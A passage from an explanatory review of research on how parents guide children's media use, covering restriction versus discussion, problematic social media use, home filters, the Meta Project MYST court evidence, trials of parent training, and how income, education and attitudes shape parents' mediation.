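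Livingstone and colleagues lean towards the hopeful interpretation. Parents did more enabling mediation if they or their children had better digital skills, and such families may be confident that they can cope. Some exposure to risk may also build resilience, which children under strict rules get less chance to develop. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure harm, so it cannot show how often these children coped. Livingstone and colleagues also accept that restriction may be reasonable for a child who is already in difficulty, even if avoiding risks means giving up some opportunities.

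### When a child cannot stop

Researchers have studied one outcome that comes closer to harm, problematic use, which means gaming or social media use that looks like an addiction. A meta-analysis by Fam, Männikkö and colleagues (2023), *Is parental mediation negatively associated with problematic media use*, combined 41 studies of 47,264 children and young people aged 5 to 22. Active mediation and co-use were each significantly correlated with problematic use, but restriction was not.

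The abstract does not give the sign of the significant correlation, so the result does not support a recommendation to talk instead of making rules. A negative correlation would fit the idea that talking helps children control their use. If it were positive, parents might be talking more because a child is already in trouble, or gaming together as a family might make children keener gamers. Fam and colleagues found more complex patterns in subgroups, and they call for better methods.

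*Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, a later review by Vossen, van den Eijnden and colleagues (2024), separates rules that parents set in advance from restrictions they impose in reaction to what a child is doing. Teenagers whose parents set rules had less problematic social media use, while those whose parents imposed reactive restrictions had more. Active mediation was not consistently linked to problematic use. Affection, responsiveness and a good relationship between parent and child predicted less problematic use more reliably than anything parents did specifically about the internet. Children whose parents ignored them to look at their own phones had more problematic use.

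Most of these studies questioned families only once, so they are weak evidence that parents should make rules early and avoid snatching the phone away. *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices* (2024) suggests that parents may be reacting to problematic use rather than causing it. It followed changes within the same families over time, which removes the influence of anything stable about a family, such as strict parents or an impulsive child. Problematic use changed what parents did, but the study detected no effect in the other direction. When a teenager showed signs of trouble, parents interfered more with ongoing internet use and seemed to give up on clear rules.

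That sequence would produce both correlations in the 2024 review even if neither kind of restriction had any effect. Teenagers in trouble would have parents who interfere a lot and have few rules left. The same reverse causation made the television studies hard to interpret, and here the researchers have some evidence that it happens.

Parents' rules may still prevent problematic social media use, even where they cannot cure it. According to *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use* (2025), hardly any studies have followed families over time, and those that did failed to separate prevention from cure. To test prevention, researchers need to start with teenagers who have no symptoms and track who develops them. A rule about phones in bedrooms might prevent symptoms in those teenagers but not help a 15-year-old who already scrolls until three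 in the morning.

Rules are more clearly linked to the amount of use. *How parental mediation relates to digital device use* (2026), a survey of primary and secondary school students, found that restriction was associated with less time on devices and less use for entertainment, while co-use and active mediation were associated with better relationships between parent and child. Talking might help indirectly if good relationships protect teenagers from problematic use, as the 2024 review suggests, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that either link is causal.

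### Meta's unpublished survey

Meta, which owns Instagram and offers parental controls, studied the same question with the University of Chicago in Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. In February 2026, the lawyer Mark Lanier read parts of the findings to a Los Angeles jury while questioning Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Lanier represented a 20-year-old plaintiff, identified as KGM, who blamed Instagram and YouTube for an addiction that began in childhood.

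Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026) quotes the transcript. According to one passage, "parental and household factors have little association" with how attentive teenagers said they were to their own social media use. In another, Meta's researchers found no association between parental supervision and teenagers' attentiveness or capability, whether parents or teenagers reported the supervision. Teenagers with more bad experiences in childhood, such as bullying or closeness to someone with a drinking problem, reported less attentiveness.

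Lanier argued that the company, not parents, should therefore answer for the harm. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against Meta, goes further and presents the result as proof that the product's design is powerful and the parental tools are inadequate.

Mosseri had approved the study but testified that he could not remember it. Meta's lawyers replied that the study was about whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted, American Bazaar reports. That distinction is fair, but in the same testimony Mosseri defined problematic use as "someone spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about", according to PBS. If the lawyers' description is right, the study measured something very close to what Meta itself calls problematic use.

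The larger difficulty is that finding no association does not show that supervision has no effect. Parents tend to supervise when they see a problem, so in a hypothetical survey of 100 supervised and 100 unsupervised teenagers, 60 of the supervised group might be inclined to lose track of time on their phones, compared with 45 of the others. If supervision helps 15 of those 60, then 45 teenagers in each group still lose track of time. The survey would show no association, even though supervision helped a quarter of those who needed it.

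Vague questions about supervision could also hide an effect, and the passages read in court include no figure for what counts as "little association". Meta never published the study, so outside researchers have been unable to check either problem. The result should not be dismissed, though, because the 2024 study of changes within families also found that parents' restrictions made no difference to problematic use, and it was much better protected against this sort of cancelling out.

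On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable and awarded $6 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Both companies said they would appeal, and in June a judge refused them a new trial. The verdict concerned the companies' responsibility for one woman's injuries and did not settle whether supervision works in other families.

### Do home filters work?

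A filter should be easier to test than a conversation because it has a single function. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash looked at whether teenagers in homes with filters saw less nudity or sex online. They first used EU Kids Online interviews from 2010, which provided 13,176 usable pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16. Parents said whether they used a filter, and children answered the sensitive questions on paper and sealed their answers in an envelope.

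In homes without a filter, 23% of the children had seen sexual material online in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with one. About 15 households would have to install a filter to prevent one child from seeing such material. Przybylski and Nash had decided to count the effect as useful only if that number was below ten, so they judged it too small to matter in practice.

The threshold comes from medicine, and the effect looks larger as a proportion. A drop in exposure from 23% to 16% is a relative cut of nearly 30%, about what the invented education campaign achieved among the families who practised it. But only 23% of parents used filters, so even if the filters caused the whole difference, they removed about 7% of all exposure (0.23 × 0.29).

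Filters probably did not cause the whole seven-point gap. Parents of 11-year-olds used them about twice as often as parents of 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds were nearly five times as likely to have seen sexual material. A rough calculation from the published percentages, assuming equal numbers of children at each age, shows that age alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points even if filters did nothing, which leaves perhaps four points that age does not explain.

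Przybylski and Nash then recruited 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents, and registered their analysis in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. Nearly half of the parents used filters. This time, 39% of teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their home had a filter. In homes with filters, 14% had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% in homes without. Some parents may have installed the filter after finding out what their child had been watching.

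Przybylski and Nash call this conclusive evidence that filters do not work, which is too strong. With this sample size, the margin of error on the difference is about six points either way, so they could easily have missed a benefit of three or four. The survey also relied on parents to know whether a filter was running. British providers switched filters on by default for new customers, so some parents may have had one without realising, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

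The survey also does not show where the teenagers saw the material. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, objects that they may have seen it outside the filtered home. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it is less useful to parents, who presumably care what their child sees anywhere, not only at home. In an earlier study of 1,030 interviews, described by the Oxford Internet Institute, Przybylski and Nash also found that home filters did not reduce the chance of upsetting experiences online.

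These results are as much a problem for built-in safety as for parents. A filter that is on by default does well on reach and correct use, because it reaches families who would never have installed one. But if filters have almost no effect when used, the product of reach, correct use and effect is also close to zero. Przybylski and Nash want randomised trials that assign filters to homes by chance, along with technical checks of what the filters block and what teenagers see.

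### What restriction costs

Filters and bans also block things that children need. A filter that blocks pornography may also block advice on sexual health, and Przybylski and Nash note that this most affects lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers, who often have nowhere else to ask. Bans also keep children from more ordinary activities. In the European survey, going from low to high restriction at a medium level of enabling mediation was associated with a fall of 0.82 in opportunities and 0.47 in risks. These falls are not equally important, since a parent might gladly give up many video clips to avoid one episode of bullying, but some of the lost activities are schoolwork, news and talking to friends.

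Restriction is also associated with more family conflict, according to research by Beyens and Beullens that Zhou (2024) cites in *Parenting With Chinese Characteristics in the Digital Age*. Some of that conflict may have led to the rules rather than resulted from them. The amount of conflict could also depend on what a rule means to the child. Zhou interviewed 18 middle-class parents in Chinese cities and connects their restrictions with *guan*, a Chinese term for raising children that combines control with care and sacrifice. A child who sees a time limit as care may resent it less than one who sees it as an insult, but Zhou did not interview the children.

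Secrecy may be the most serious drawback of restrictions, because it makes a parent's other efforts less effective. In the European survey, children whose parents restricted them more came to those parents for help less often (r = -.22), and Livingstone and colleagues suspect that these children learn not to draw attention to what they do online. Age may explain part of this correlation, since younger children face more restrictions and probably have fewer online problems. But a 13-year-old who gets a threatening message on a forbidden app has to admit to breaking the rule before asking a parent for help.

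## Can parents be trained to protect children better?

A trial can avoid the main weakness of surveys by offering a course to randomly chosen parents and comparing their children with everyone else's. It also tests something a school or government can do, since it can offer parents a course but can't order them to be patient and well informed.

Few studies have tested courses that teach parents to keep children safe with digital technology. Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices*, searched seven databases and found 11, published from 2012 to 2024. Six assigned families at random, and the other five were quasi-experiments, which test a course without random assignment. The largest had 360 families, and none of the studies followed families for longer than four months.

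Zgambo and colleagues could pool results only for screen time, using eight of the studies. In five randomised trials with 1,091 participants, children of trained parents averaged 0.47 standard deviations less screen time than children of untrained parents (Hedges' g = -0.47, 95% interval -0.85 to -0.08). This means the average child of trained parents spent less time on screens than about 68% of children of untrained parents.

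However, the results varied widely between trials. I-squared, the share of the variation between trials that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 88%. One trial, which compared training with ordinary care, found almost no effect (-0.05), while another found a very large one (-1.22). The average effect is therefore a poor predictor of how well a new course would work.

The pooled result of three quasi-experiments is too imprecise to show whether screen time fell or rose. Zgambo and colleagues report a "large effect" of 1.90, but the confidence interval runs from -4.36 to 8.16, which includes very large changes in either direction. The reported p-value of less than .001 cannot belong to this estimate, since an interval that wide implies a p-value of about .55. It may come from a separate test of whether the studies differ. One of the three studies had only 12 participants. The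 average across all eight studies shows no clear effect when that study is included, but a significant reduction of 0.64 when it is excluded.

At least four of the five randomised trials concerned infants or preschool children. The success of parent training depends much more on the child's cooperation when she is 14 and has her own phone than when she is three and a parent can take the tablet away.

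### An hour of lessons by phone

The largest effect came from a 2021 Malaysian trial, reported in *Stop and Play Digital Health Education Intervention for Reducing Excessive Screen Time* (Raj, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 360 mothers of three- and four-year-olds from 16 government preschools in low-income communities. The children averaged more than four and a half hours of screen time a day. The researchers randomised whole preschools so that mothers who received the lessons would not pass them on to mothers in the comparison group at the same preschool.

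For four weeks, mothers at half of the preschools received lessons on WhatsApp. They got three animated videos of about three minutes each, a video of other mothers' success stories and two infographics. In the last week they could ask the researcher for advice in a private chat, and 102 of the 180 did. The course took about an hour in total and encouraged mothers to set realistic goals and let children play on their own. Mothers said activities such as homemade play dough and indoor bowling replaced screens.

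Three months after the course, screen time in the trained group had fallen by 202 minutes a day relative to the comparison group, or about 70% of the starting level. Similar earlier trials had found reductions of 25 to 37 minutes. Raj and colleagues suggest that the reopening of preschools after a lockdown contributed, but children in both groups went back, so reopening alone cannot explain the difference between them.

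A simpler explanation is that some of the trained mothers, who reported the screen time themselves, may have given what they now knew to be the right answer. They had just spent a month learning that more than an hour a day is too much. Raj and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They compared 18 mothers' questionnaires with screenshots of their screen-time diaries, and 15 matched, but the same mothers had kept the diaries.

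### What the internet provider recorded

In a trial in Chile, Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches sent weekly text messages to parents and measured the results with data from the internet provider rather than self-reports (*Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, 2017). The 7,707 families had children in seventh or eighth grade who had received a free computer and a year's internet access from a government programme for high-achieving pupils from poor households. The children spent about three hours a day online.

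For 14 weeks, one group of parents received only a message expressing hope that their child would make good use of the computer. A second group also learned how many megabytes their child had downloaded that week, and whether this was more or less than a typical child downloaded. A third group was instead offered help installing parental controls, and a fourth received both the figures and the offer.

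Messages telling parents how much their children used the internet cut that use by 6–10%, or roughly 11 to 18 minutes a day, and the reduction lasted after the messages stopped. Help with parental controls had no significant effect. Some parents who received the messages punished their children more, while others had calm discussions with them more often. Gallego and colleagues report that the largest reductions came in families where children used the internet heavily but their parents had not thought it was too much. This suggests that some parents fail to act simply because they do not know how much their children are online.

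The Chilean families received messages rather than a full course, and their children were much older than those in Malaysia, so self-reporting cannot explain the whole difference between 10% and 70%. Still, the 10% figure is easier to trust. It also covers every family that was sent the messages, including those that ignored them, so it already reflects both how often families used the messages correctly and how well the messages worked when used.

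The trial enrolled about 24% of the 32,270 families who had received computers with free internet. Under the accounting rule, if harm fell in proportion to use, the messages would remove about 1.4% to 2.4% of all harm (0.24 × 0.06 to 0.24 × 0.10). A ministry that texted every parent might remove the full 6–10%. But harm probably does not fall in exact proportion to data use, and the provider's data could not distinguish homework videos from threats.

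### Between the course and the harm

A course for parents protects a child only if the parents learn something and then change what they do at home. That change must then help the child meet less danger or cope with it better, and so come to less harm. Researchers have tested the early steps much more often than the final reduction in harm.

Parents do learn from training. The Malaysian mothers gained about seven points on a 19-point knowledge test. Parents also leave a lesson with good intentions, as Roberto, Eden and colleagues (2017) found at an American middle school in *The Short-term Effects of a Cyberbullying Prevention Intervention for Parents*. The 51 parents in the study attended a one-hour talk by the Arizona Attorney General's office about bullying by phone or internet. The talk advised parents to tell their children to save the evidence, not to retaliate and to tell an adult.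 The researchers randomly assigned parents to fill in a questionnaire either before or after the talk.

Parents who had heard the talk were more likely to think that someone might bully their child online, and they intended more strongly to give all three pieces of advice. The differences were between 0.63 and 0.79 standard deviations. But these parents had heard the recommended answers minutes earlier, and the questionnaire did not cover whether they later had the conversation. Because the comparison group then heard the talk too, no untrained parents remained for a later comparison.

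It is less certain that training changes what parents do. In a Belgian study reviewed by Zgambo and colleagues, De Lepeleere and colleagues found that online training videos made no significant difference to parents' rules about television and games, their explanations or their monitoring of games. A more intensive course did better. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Structured Parent Training Program on Parents' Active Mediation*, recruited 62 Chinese parents of teenagers with problematic smartphone use. Half attended six two-hour sessions, where psychologists taught them to listen, express worries without blame and work out solutions with their child. They practised through role-play and homework.

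The trained parents reported discussing smartphone use more often than the others, and the gap was wider two months later. The researchers suggest that parents improved with practice. But by then each trained parent's average score was between 4.42 and 5 on a five-point scale, so they may have learned which answers a good parent gives. (Four whole-number answers cannot average 4.42, which suggests an error in the published figures.) The trial did not test whether the teenagers' smartphone use changed.

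There is little evidence on whether training parents reduces harm to children. One of the 11 studies reviewed by Zgambo and colleagues, by Uludaşdemir and Küçük, tested a five-week online course in Türkiye for teenagers who had bullied others online and for their parents. The parents became more aware of cyberbullying, but the teenagers reported no significant change in how often they bullied others or were bullied. With only 64 families, the study had about a 50% chance of missing a benefit of half a standard deviation, so the course may still have had a useful effect. None of the 11 studies measured exposure to inappropriate content, grooming or sexual exploitation.

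Training can reduce harm in at least one related setting. *Exploring nursing interventions in family-based approaches for preventing bullying* describes a 2014 Australian trial by Healy and Sanders with 111 families whose children, aged 6 to 12, were chronically bullied. A three-month family programme significantly reduced both the bullying and the children's distress. The programme dealt with bullying in general, and the families already had a serious problem, so there was more harm to reduce than there would be in a course for all parents.

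Sleep is another outcome that matters more than minutes of screen time. In *Effectiveness of a Parent-Based eHealth Intervention* (Peng, Wen and Lau, 2025), parents of Chinese preschoolers received 12 weekly online lessons on exercise, diet and sleep, while a comparison group received only electronic leaflets. The trained parents' children fell asleep faster, as measured by wrist devices. The size of the benefit is unclear, because the published estimate of 21 minutes lies outside its own interval of 6 to 16 minutes. The course taught parents about sleep directly, so the children might have slept better even without a change in screen time.

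According to a summary by the app company Screenwise, a 2026 meta-analysis by Machell, Ewin and others covered ten studies with about 1,700 young children and found the evidence on sleep and body weight too limited for firm conclusions.

When a course reduces screen time, it may not do so in the way its designers intended. Zgambo and colleagues conclude that better knowledge and skills led to the reductions, but the trials mostly show only that knowledge and skills improved and screen time fell after the same course. In Chile, messages that arrived on the same day each week cut internet use more than messages on random days, and the difference was about as large as the effect of the information itself. Predictable reminders may therefore cause some of the reduction that researchers credit to knowledge.

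### Teaching parents about AI

The closest thing to a trial of AI lessons for parents tested a broader course on online security and privacy. Chen, Distler and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Parents to Support Children's Online Security and Privacy*, recruited 320 American parents of children in grades 6 to 9. Over 12 weeks, parents in the trained group received six videos totaling 29 minutes. The last video, just over five minutes long, covered the risks of generative AI, along with deepfakes and sexual blackmail. It advised parents to talk without judging and to learn about the technology with their child.

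The videos improved parents' awareness, their confidence and how they talked with their children about security, and parents who started with low awareness gained the most. Parents reported all of these results themselves. The questionnaires covered online risks in general, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the few minutes of video about AI, and it did not measure what happened to the children.

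Few studies of families and AI have tested whether training parents protects children. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on families and language models, lists studies of parents' concerns about teenagers' AI use, their willingness to accept AI support for autistic children and their wishes for safer design. Those studies can help designers write a course for parents, but testing the course would require following the children. A chatbot company could repeat the Chilean experiment with its own records, for example by telling randomly chosen parents how often their teenager chats after midnight. The company would also need to ask the teenagers how they were, since they could be chatting less at night because they were sleeping better or because they had moved to another app.

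### Who signs up, and who finishes

The trials asked very different amounts of parents, and they kept very different shares of them.

| Trial | What trained parents had to do | Trained parents in the final results |
|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, Malaysia | About 1 hour over 4 weeks | 177 of 180 (98%) |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues, China | 12 hours over 6 weeks, plus homework | 29 of 31 (94%) |
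| Peng and colleagues, China | 12 weekly online lessons with goals and feedback | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Chen, Distler and colleagues, United States | 29 minutes of video over 12 weeks | 88 of 185 (48%) |

Part of the difference comes from how the trials counted parents. The Malaysian trial counted mothers who filled in the questionnaires, and Raj and colleagues could not verify that all of them had watched the videos. The American trial excluded parents who dropped out or who finished an episode in less time than the video lasted. This makes its trained group look unusually diligent, because the comparison group did not have to meet the same standard and kept 113 of its 135 parents (84%). If the videos prevented 30% of harm in the 48% of families who finished them and none in the rest, the benefit across all invited families would be about 14% (0.48 × 0.30).

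The benefits also don't always last. In a Thai study of 70 parents by Boonmun and colleagues, trained parents did more to limit their children's screen time two weeks into the study, but the gap had halved by two months and was no longer statistically significant. The reduction in the Chilean study lasted through the 12 weeks of follow-up. Nobody has followed these families for years, so it isn't known whether training the parents of a three-year-old still helps later in childhood.

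Zgambo and colleagues give no cost per family for any of the 11 studies. Sending a video to one more parent costs almost nothing, while the Saturday course needed two psychologists for 31 parents. If both psychologists attended every session, together they spent about 46 minutes per parent, not counting preparation.

The parents who join may also be the ones who need the least help. In most of the 11 studies, more than 80% of the parents were mothers. The Saturday course excluded anyone whose work or health ruled out weekly sessions, and the American parents had well above average socioeconomic status. But this can be avoided, since the Malaysian and Chilean trials recruited poorer families and reached them on their phones.

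## Which families guide their children's media use, and how?

Most parents never take a course on online safety, so how they guide their children depends on what they already know, how much time they have and what they think good parents do. If better-off parents give more guidance, a policy that relies on parents will protect children from better-off families best, even though every family gets the same advice.

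In 2010 EU Kids Online interviewed 25,142 internet users aged 9 to 16 in 25 European countries, along with one parent of each. Duerager and Livingstone report in *How can parents support children's internet safety?* that parents of higher socioeconomic status (a mix of income, education and occupation) talked with their children more about the internet, joined them more in online activities and gave them more safety advice. Parents with lower status, less education and less confidence online were more likely to restrict their children's internet use, perhaps because they felt less sure how to guide them in other ways. Duerager and Livingstone do not say how large these differences were.

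### Do less educated parents restrict more?

Helsper, Veltri and Livingstone (2024) write in *Parental mediation of children's online risks* that they found "no research that links restrictive mediation to either social status or skill". This is wrong as a summary of earlier research. The same paragraph cites studies in which less educated and less skilled parents lean towards restriction, and Livingstone herself co-wrote the earlier report that made this link.

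Their own results are more useful. They come from the 2015 survey of 6,400 parents in eight countries that linked enabling mediation to both more opportunities and more risks. Parents rated their standing in their country on a ten-step ladder, their digital skills, and how much control they felt they had over protecting their child online. The table shows how many standard deviations each kind of mediation changes when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

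| Factor | Enabling mediation | Restrictive mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Social status | .03 | .01 (not significant) |
| Parent's digital skills | .06 | .04 |
| Parent's sense of control | .20 | -.12 |
| Child's age | .05 | .39 |

Parents' social status is only weakly related to enabling mediation. A parent on the top step of the social ladder would score only about 0.15 standard deviations higher than one on the bottom step. A parent who feels completely in control would score about 0.9 standard deviations higher than one who feels no control. But some parents may feel in control because they already do a lot to guide their children's media use, so raising parents' confidence would not necessarily change what they do.

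The figures for restriction may have the wrong sign. Taken at face value, they show parents restricting older children more, whereas Duerager and Livingstone found that parents relax their rules as children grow up. They also show Swedish parents as the most restrictive of the eight nationalities, although an earlier analysis of the same survey put them among the least. A high score on this scale probably means more freedom. If so, parents who feel in control restrict more, and skilled parents restrict slightly less. The result for social status would barely change, because .01 is close to zero whether it is positive or negative.

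The two surveys' findings about status could still both be right. Education may make parents more skilled and confident, which may lead them to talk more with their children. Helsper and colleagues compare parents with equal skills and an equal sense of control, which would remove much of that effect. The survey's breakdown by education also includes only medium and high levels, so it provides little information about the parents with the least schooling, who would probably differ most from the rest.

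"More restrictive" can also mean either that parents set more rules or that rules make up more of their guidance. If two mothers each have five rules about the internet, but one talks with her child about it ten times a month and the other twice, the second is more restrictive only in the latter sense. This ambiguity may explain a disagreement about the 2010 survey. *How parents of young children manage digital devices at home* (Livingstone, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2015) reports that parents of every status were equally likely to set rules in that survey, while higher-income parents did more active mediation. The evidence that better-off parents talk more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they restrict less.

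### Skills, income and single parents

Differences in digital skill between groups of parents can be quite small. Nikken and Opree (2018), in *Guiding Young Children's Digital Media Use*, surveyed Dutch parents of children aged 1 to 9. Of more than 5,000 parents invited, 1,029 responded, and the analysis covers the 781 who stated their income. The parents rated 16 tasks from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). Basic tasks included finding an image online, and advanced ones included updating an operating system or setting parental controls.

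| Parents compared | Basic skills | Advanced skills |
|---|---|---|
| Lower / higher income | 4.15 / 4.30 | 3.85 / 3.93 |
| Lower / higher education | 4.20 / 4.31 | 3.84 / 4.00 |
| Single / two-parent family | 4.12 / 4.26 | 3.78 / 3.92 |

None of these gaps is larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, and every group found the tasks fairly easy on average. Only the income gap in basic skills and the education gap in advanced skills are statistically significant by the usual standard. Nikken and Opree use a looser standard and also count three of the others. The parents rated themselves, so the figures may reflect confidence as much as ability.

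Parents' skills mattered much more than family background for how easy they found it to guide their children's media use. Income, education, marital status and the parent's sex together explained at most 6% of the variation in ease or in parents' concerns. Among parents with similar family backgrounds, those with better basic skills found it easier to talk about media and use it with their children (a standardised coefficient of .35), and those with better advanced skills found it easier to use technical restrictions (.41).

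Before Nikken and Opree controlled for skills and other differences, the coefficients linking income to how easy parents found each practice were .14 for setting rules, .10 for technical restrictions, and .07 for talking and joint use. For education, no coefficient was larger than .05 in either direction. Poorer parents therefore found rules somewhat harder to apply than richer parents, so if they rely on rules more, ease is probably not the reason. However, these figures measure how easy parents found each practice, which may differ from how often they used it.

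Single parents were more concerned about their children's media use than parents in two-parent families, though they didn't find guidance harder. Their children were about twice as likely to have a television in the bedroom (24.5% compared with 12.9%) and were more skilled with media. Nikken and Opree suggest that a child's time alone with a screen may give a single parent some rest.

The children's ages may account for part of this, because the comparison of bedrooms does not adjust for age. Many couples separate some years after a child is born, so the single parents in the survey may have had older children on average. An 8-year-old is more likely than a 2-year-old to have a television and know how to use it, whether the child lives with one parent or two.

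### Time, money, migration and values

Interviews help to explain how family circumstances lead parents to set rules or talk with their children about media. Livingstone and colleagues analysed interviews from visits to 70 families with children under eight, ten each in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom. In 14 families, income was around or below the national average and the mother had no education beyond secondary school. In 29, income was in the same range but the mother had been to college or university. Another 25 had a higher income and a mother with that level of education, and only two had a higher income and a mother without it.

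Parents in the first group often had too little time to share media with their children, and some used television or tablets to keep them occupied during housework. Wealthier parents also ran out of energy. A British mother said she felt extremely guilty that she and her husband, when exhausted from full-time work, sometimes let their son play on a computer or phone for an hour.

Lower income did not usually mean fewer devices. Homes in the first group often had many, although they were less likely to be the newest models. Parents supervised expensive devices closely, possibly because they could not easily replace them. A father who supervises his daughter because the tablet cost a week's wages may give much the same answers on a questionnaire as one who worries about what she will see.

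Immigrant families had a particularly wide gap between children's and parents' digital skills. Nikken and Opree describe a similar problem among Hispanic immigrant parents in the United States, who often own devices but lack the basic knowledge to help their children use them for homework. The European interviews give only a few examples, though, and Livingstone and colleagues attribute one Finnish family's strictness to its Italian origins without other such families to compare it with.

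Some parents restrict media use because they believe children should respect adults' decisions. Livingstone and colleagues describe such differences using a distinction from Clark's research in the United States. Poorer and less educated families tended to value respect and closeness, which Clark calls an "ethic of respectful connectedness". Richer and more educated families tended to put more weight on children's self-expression and self-control, an "ethic of expressive empowerment". In the European interviews, respectful connectedness was loosely associated with rules and expressive empowerment with discussion, but there were many exceptions.

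Several exceptions were parents who knew a lot about technology. A Czech couple in the group with less income and education worked in computing, and they treated digital media as an ordinary activity like reading or playing a board game. But a Finnish single father who also worked in computing used passwords, firewalls and time limits because he worried about bullying and strangers. Parents who worked on screens at home undermined their own limits, and some fathers let gaming sessions with their sons run on for hours.

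Livingstone and colleagues think education matters more than income, because college-educated mothers with low incomes were generally confident and preferred discussion to rules. But the sample is small, and the mix of countries differs between social classes. None of the 14 families with less income and education was British or Russian, and four were Italian. Nine of the 29 families with low incomes and college-educated mothers were Russian. Some of the apparent effect of education may therefore be a difference between countries.

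### What parents think, and what their children do

Parents' attitudes may predict how they guide their children's media use better than their income or schooling does. A meta-analysis of 32 studies published from 1992 to 2019, with more than 21,000 participants, found that parents' attitudes and involvement were stronger predictors than demographic factors, although the child's age also mattered for restriction. Parents with a negative attitude to media restricted their children's use more (r = .161), and more involved parents did more active mediation (r = .156).

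Each correlation accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation between parents. A correlation of .16, converted in the same way as those for television, means that 58 of every 100 parents with a more negative attitude would be in the more restrictive half, compared with 42 of every 100 other parents. The result for involvement is also close to circular, because a parent who talks with a child about media is already involved in the child's life.

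Education could still matter by shaping attitudes. A mother who has used computers at work for 20 years may see them as useful to her son and so talk with him about them. Her attitude would then predict her behaviour better than her education would, but her education would still be one of the causes of that behaviour.

Studies in other countries also find that demographics are a poor guide to how parents mediate their children's media use. Shin and Li (2017), in *Parental mediation of children’s digital technology use in Singapore*, surveyed 557 parents of primary school children and found that mediation depended more on the parents' own use of technology and how they interacted with their child than on demographics. *Parents’ Beliefs About the Benefits and Detriments of Mobile Screen Technologies*, a study of Latine families in the United States, found that slightly more than half of the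 parents thought it important to combine several strategies. Nine of those parents had low incomes and 12 had middle or high incomes, and their education ranged from elementary school to a doctorate.

*How and Why Parents Guide the Media Use of Young Children* (Nikken and Schols, 2015), a survey of 896 Dutch parents, found that parents' guidance was more closely related to the media skills and activities of their children under eight than to the parents' own attitudes. A parent has little to discuss with a toddler who only watches cartoons, but has to decide quickly what to do about a 6-year-old who can find websites without help.

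All this research assumes, to some extent, that parents act on their beliefs. Zhou notes the criticism that theories of mediation treat parents as rational people who choose a strategy for its effects. The British mother who felt guilty about the hour on the computer clearly had an opinion about screens, but her guilt suggests that she didn't act on it.

### Parents who do little of anything

Some parents do very little to guide their children's media use, which averages don't show. *Styles of Digital Parental Mediation* (2025) found four profiles of American parents, based on how important they considered discussion, restriction, shared use and setting a good example. The researchers surveyed 555 parents of children aged 5 to 18 in January 2020 and kept 460 after removing incomplete or hurried responses.

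| Profile | Share of parents | Average household income | College graduates | Married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34% | about $70,200 | 59% | 77% |
| Average | 41% | about $60,200 | 48% | 72% |
| Moderately uninvolved | 17.5% | about $48,400 | 33% | 67% |
| Disengaged | 7.5% | about $32,600 | 33% | 40% |

After the researchers allowed for education, marriage and other differences, each step up a seven-step income scale multiplied parents' odds of being in the high profile rather than the disengaged one by 2.24. Education, by contrast, had no significant effect of its own, which appears to contradict the European interviews. But the disengaged profile contained only about 33 parents, and income and education tend to rise together. The estimate for education is so imprecise that a college degree could have cut the odds of being in the high profile by about 90% or nearly doubled them.

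The profiles differ mainly in how much parents value guidance, and much less in which kind they prefer. No strict group that favoured rules over conversation appeared, although the researchers had expected one. Disengaged parents scored below average on everything but came closest to average on restriction (0.97 standard deviations below, compared with 1.70 for setting an example). This fits the idea that some parents seem restrictive because they do little else. The survey measured what parents considered important, so the profiles may misjudge how much guidance children actually receive. A parent working two jobs, for example, may value conversation highly but rarely manage it.

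Some children get little guidance. In the 2010 European survey, about one parent in ten did few or none of the things the interviewers asked about. Some of these parents may have had capable 16-year-olds who needed little help. But about 15% of children wanted their parents to take more interest in what they did online, and this was especially common among those aged 9 to 12.

When parents don't guide a child's media use, someone else may. In one Italian family, a 12-year-old boy set up a YouTube profile for his 7-year-old sister with a list of videos she could choose from without coming across anything unsuitable. Grandparents and other relatives sometimes helped too. Advice addressed only to parents would not reach these helpers, although a 12-year-old is not a dependable replacement for an adult.

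Children in care may have nobody who consistently guides their media use. A foster child may move between households with different rules, and the next carer may not know about an earlier problem online or have the password for the parental controls. The European survey interviewed children at home with a parent, so it provides little evidence about those in residential care. None of the surveys described here reports separate results for children in care.

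For a child in serious conflict with a parent, more involvement from that parent could do harm. Suppose the 14-year-old who lies awake at 2 a.m. is worried about her father's violence rather than about a friend. If he reads her messages, he may find out whom she has told. Advice to talk to a parent assumes the parent is safe to talk to. A family survey that measures only how often parents check messages would count his checking as guidance.

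### When a simple rule is a reasonable choice

Restricting a child's media use can be reasonable for families short of time and skills, though experts often treat it as inferior to conversation. Livingstone and colleagues suggest that for these families it may be "something of a fall-back position", a familiar way of parenting when digital media change quickly. A mother who does not understand an app can decide in a minute that her 9-year-old may not use it, but learning enough to guide him might take several evenings she does not have.

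The 2010 survey gives some support to this choice. At every age, children whose parents restricted them more were less likely to report that something online had bothered them in the past year. Children aged 9 to 12 also tended to be upset less if their parents did more active mediation of their internet use, but this was not true of those aged 13 to 16. Parents and children answered only once, so the survey cannot show that the rules protected anyone. Children who are rarely online also have fewer chances to meet something upsetting.

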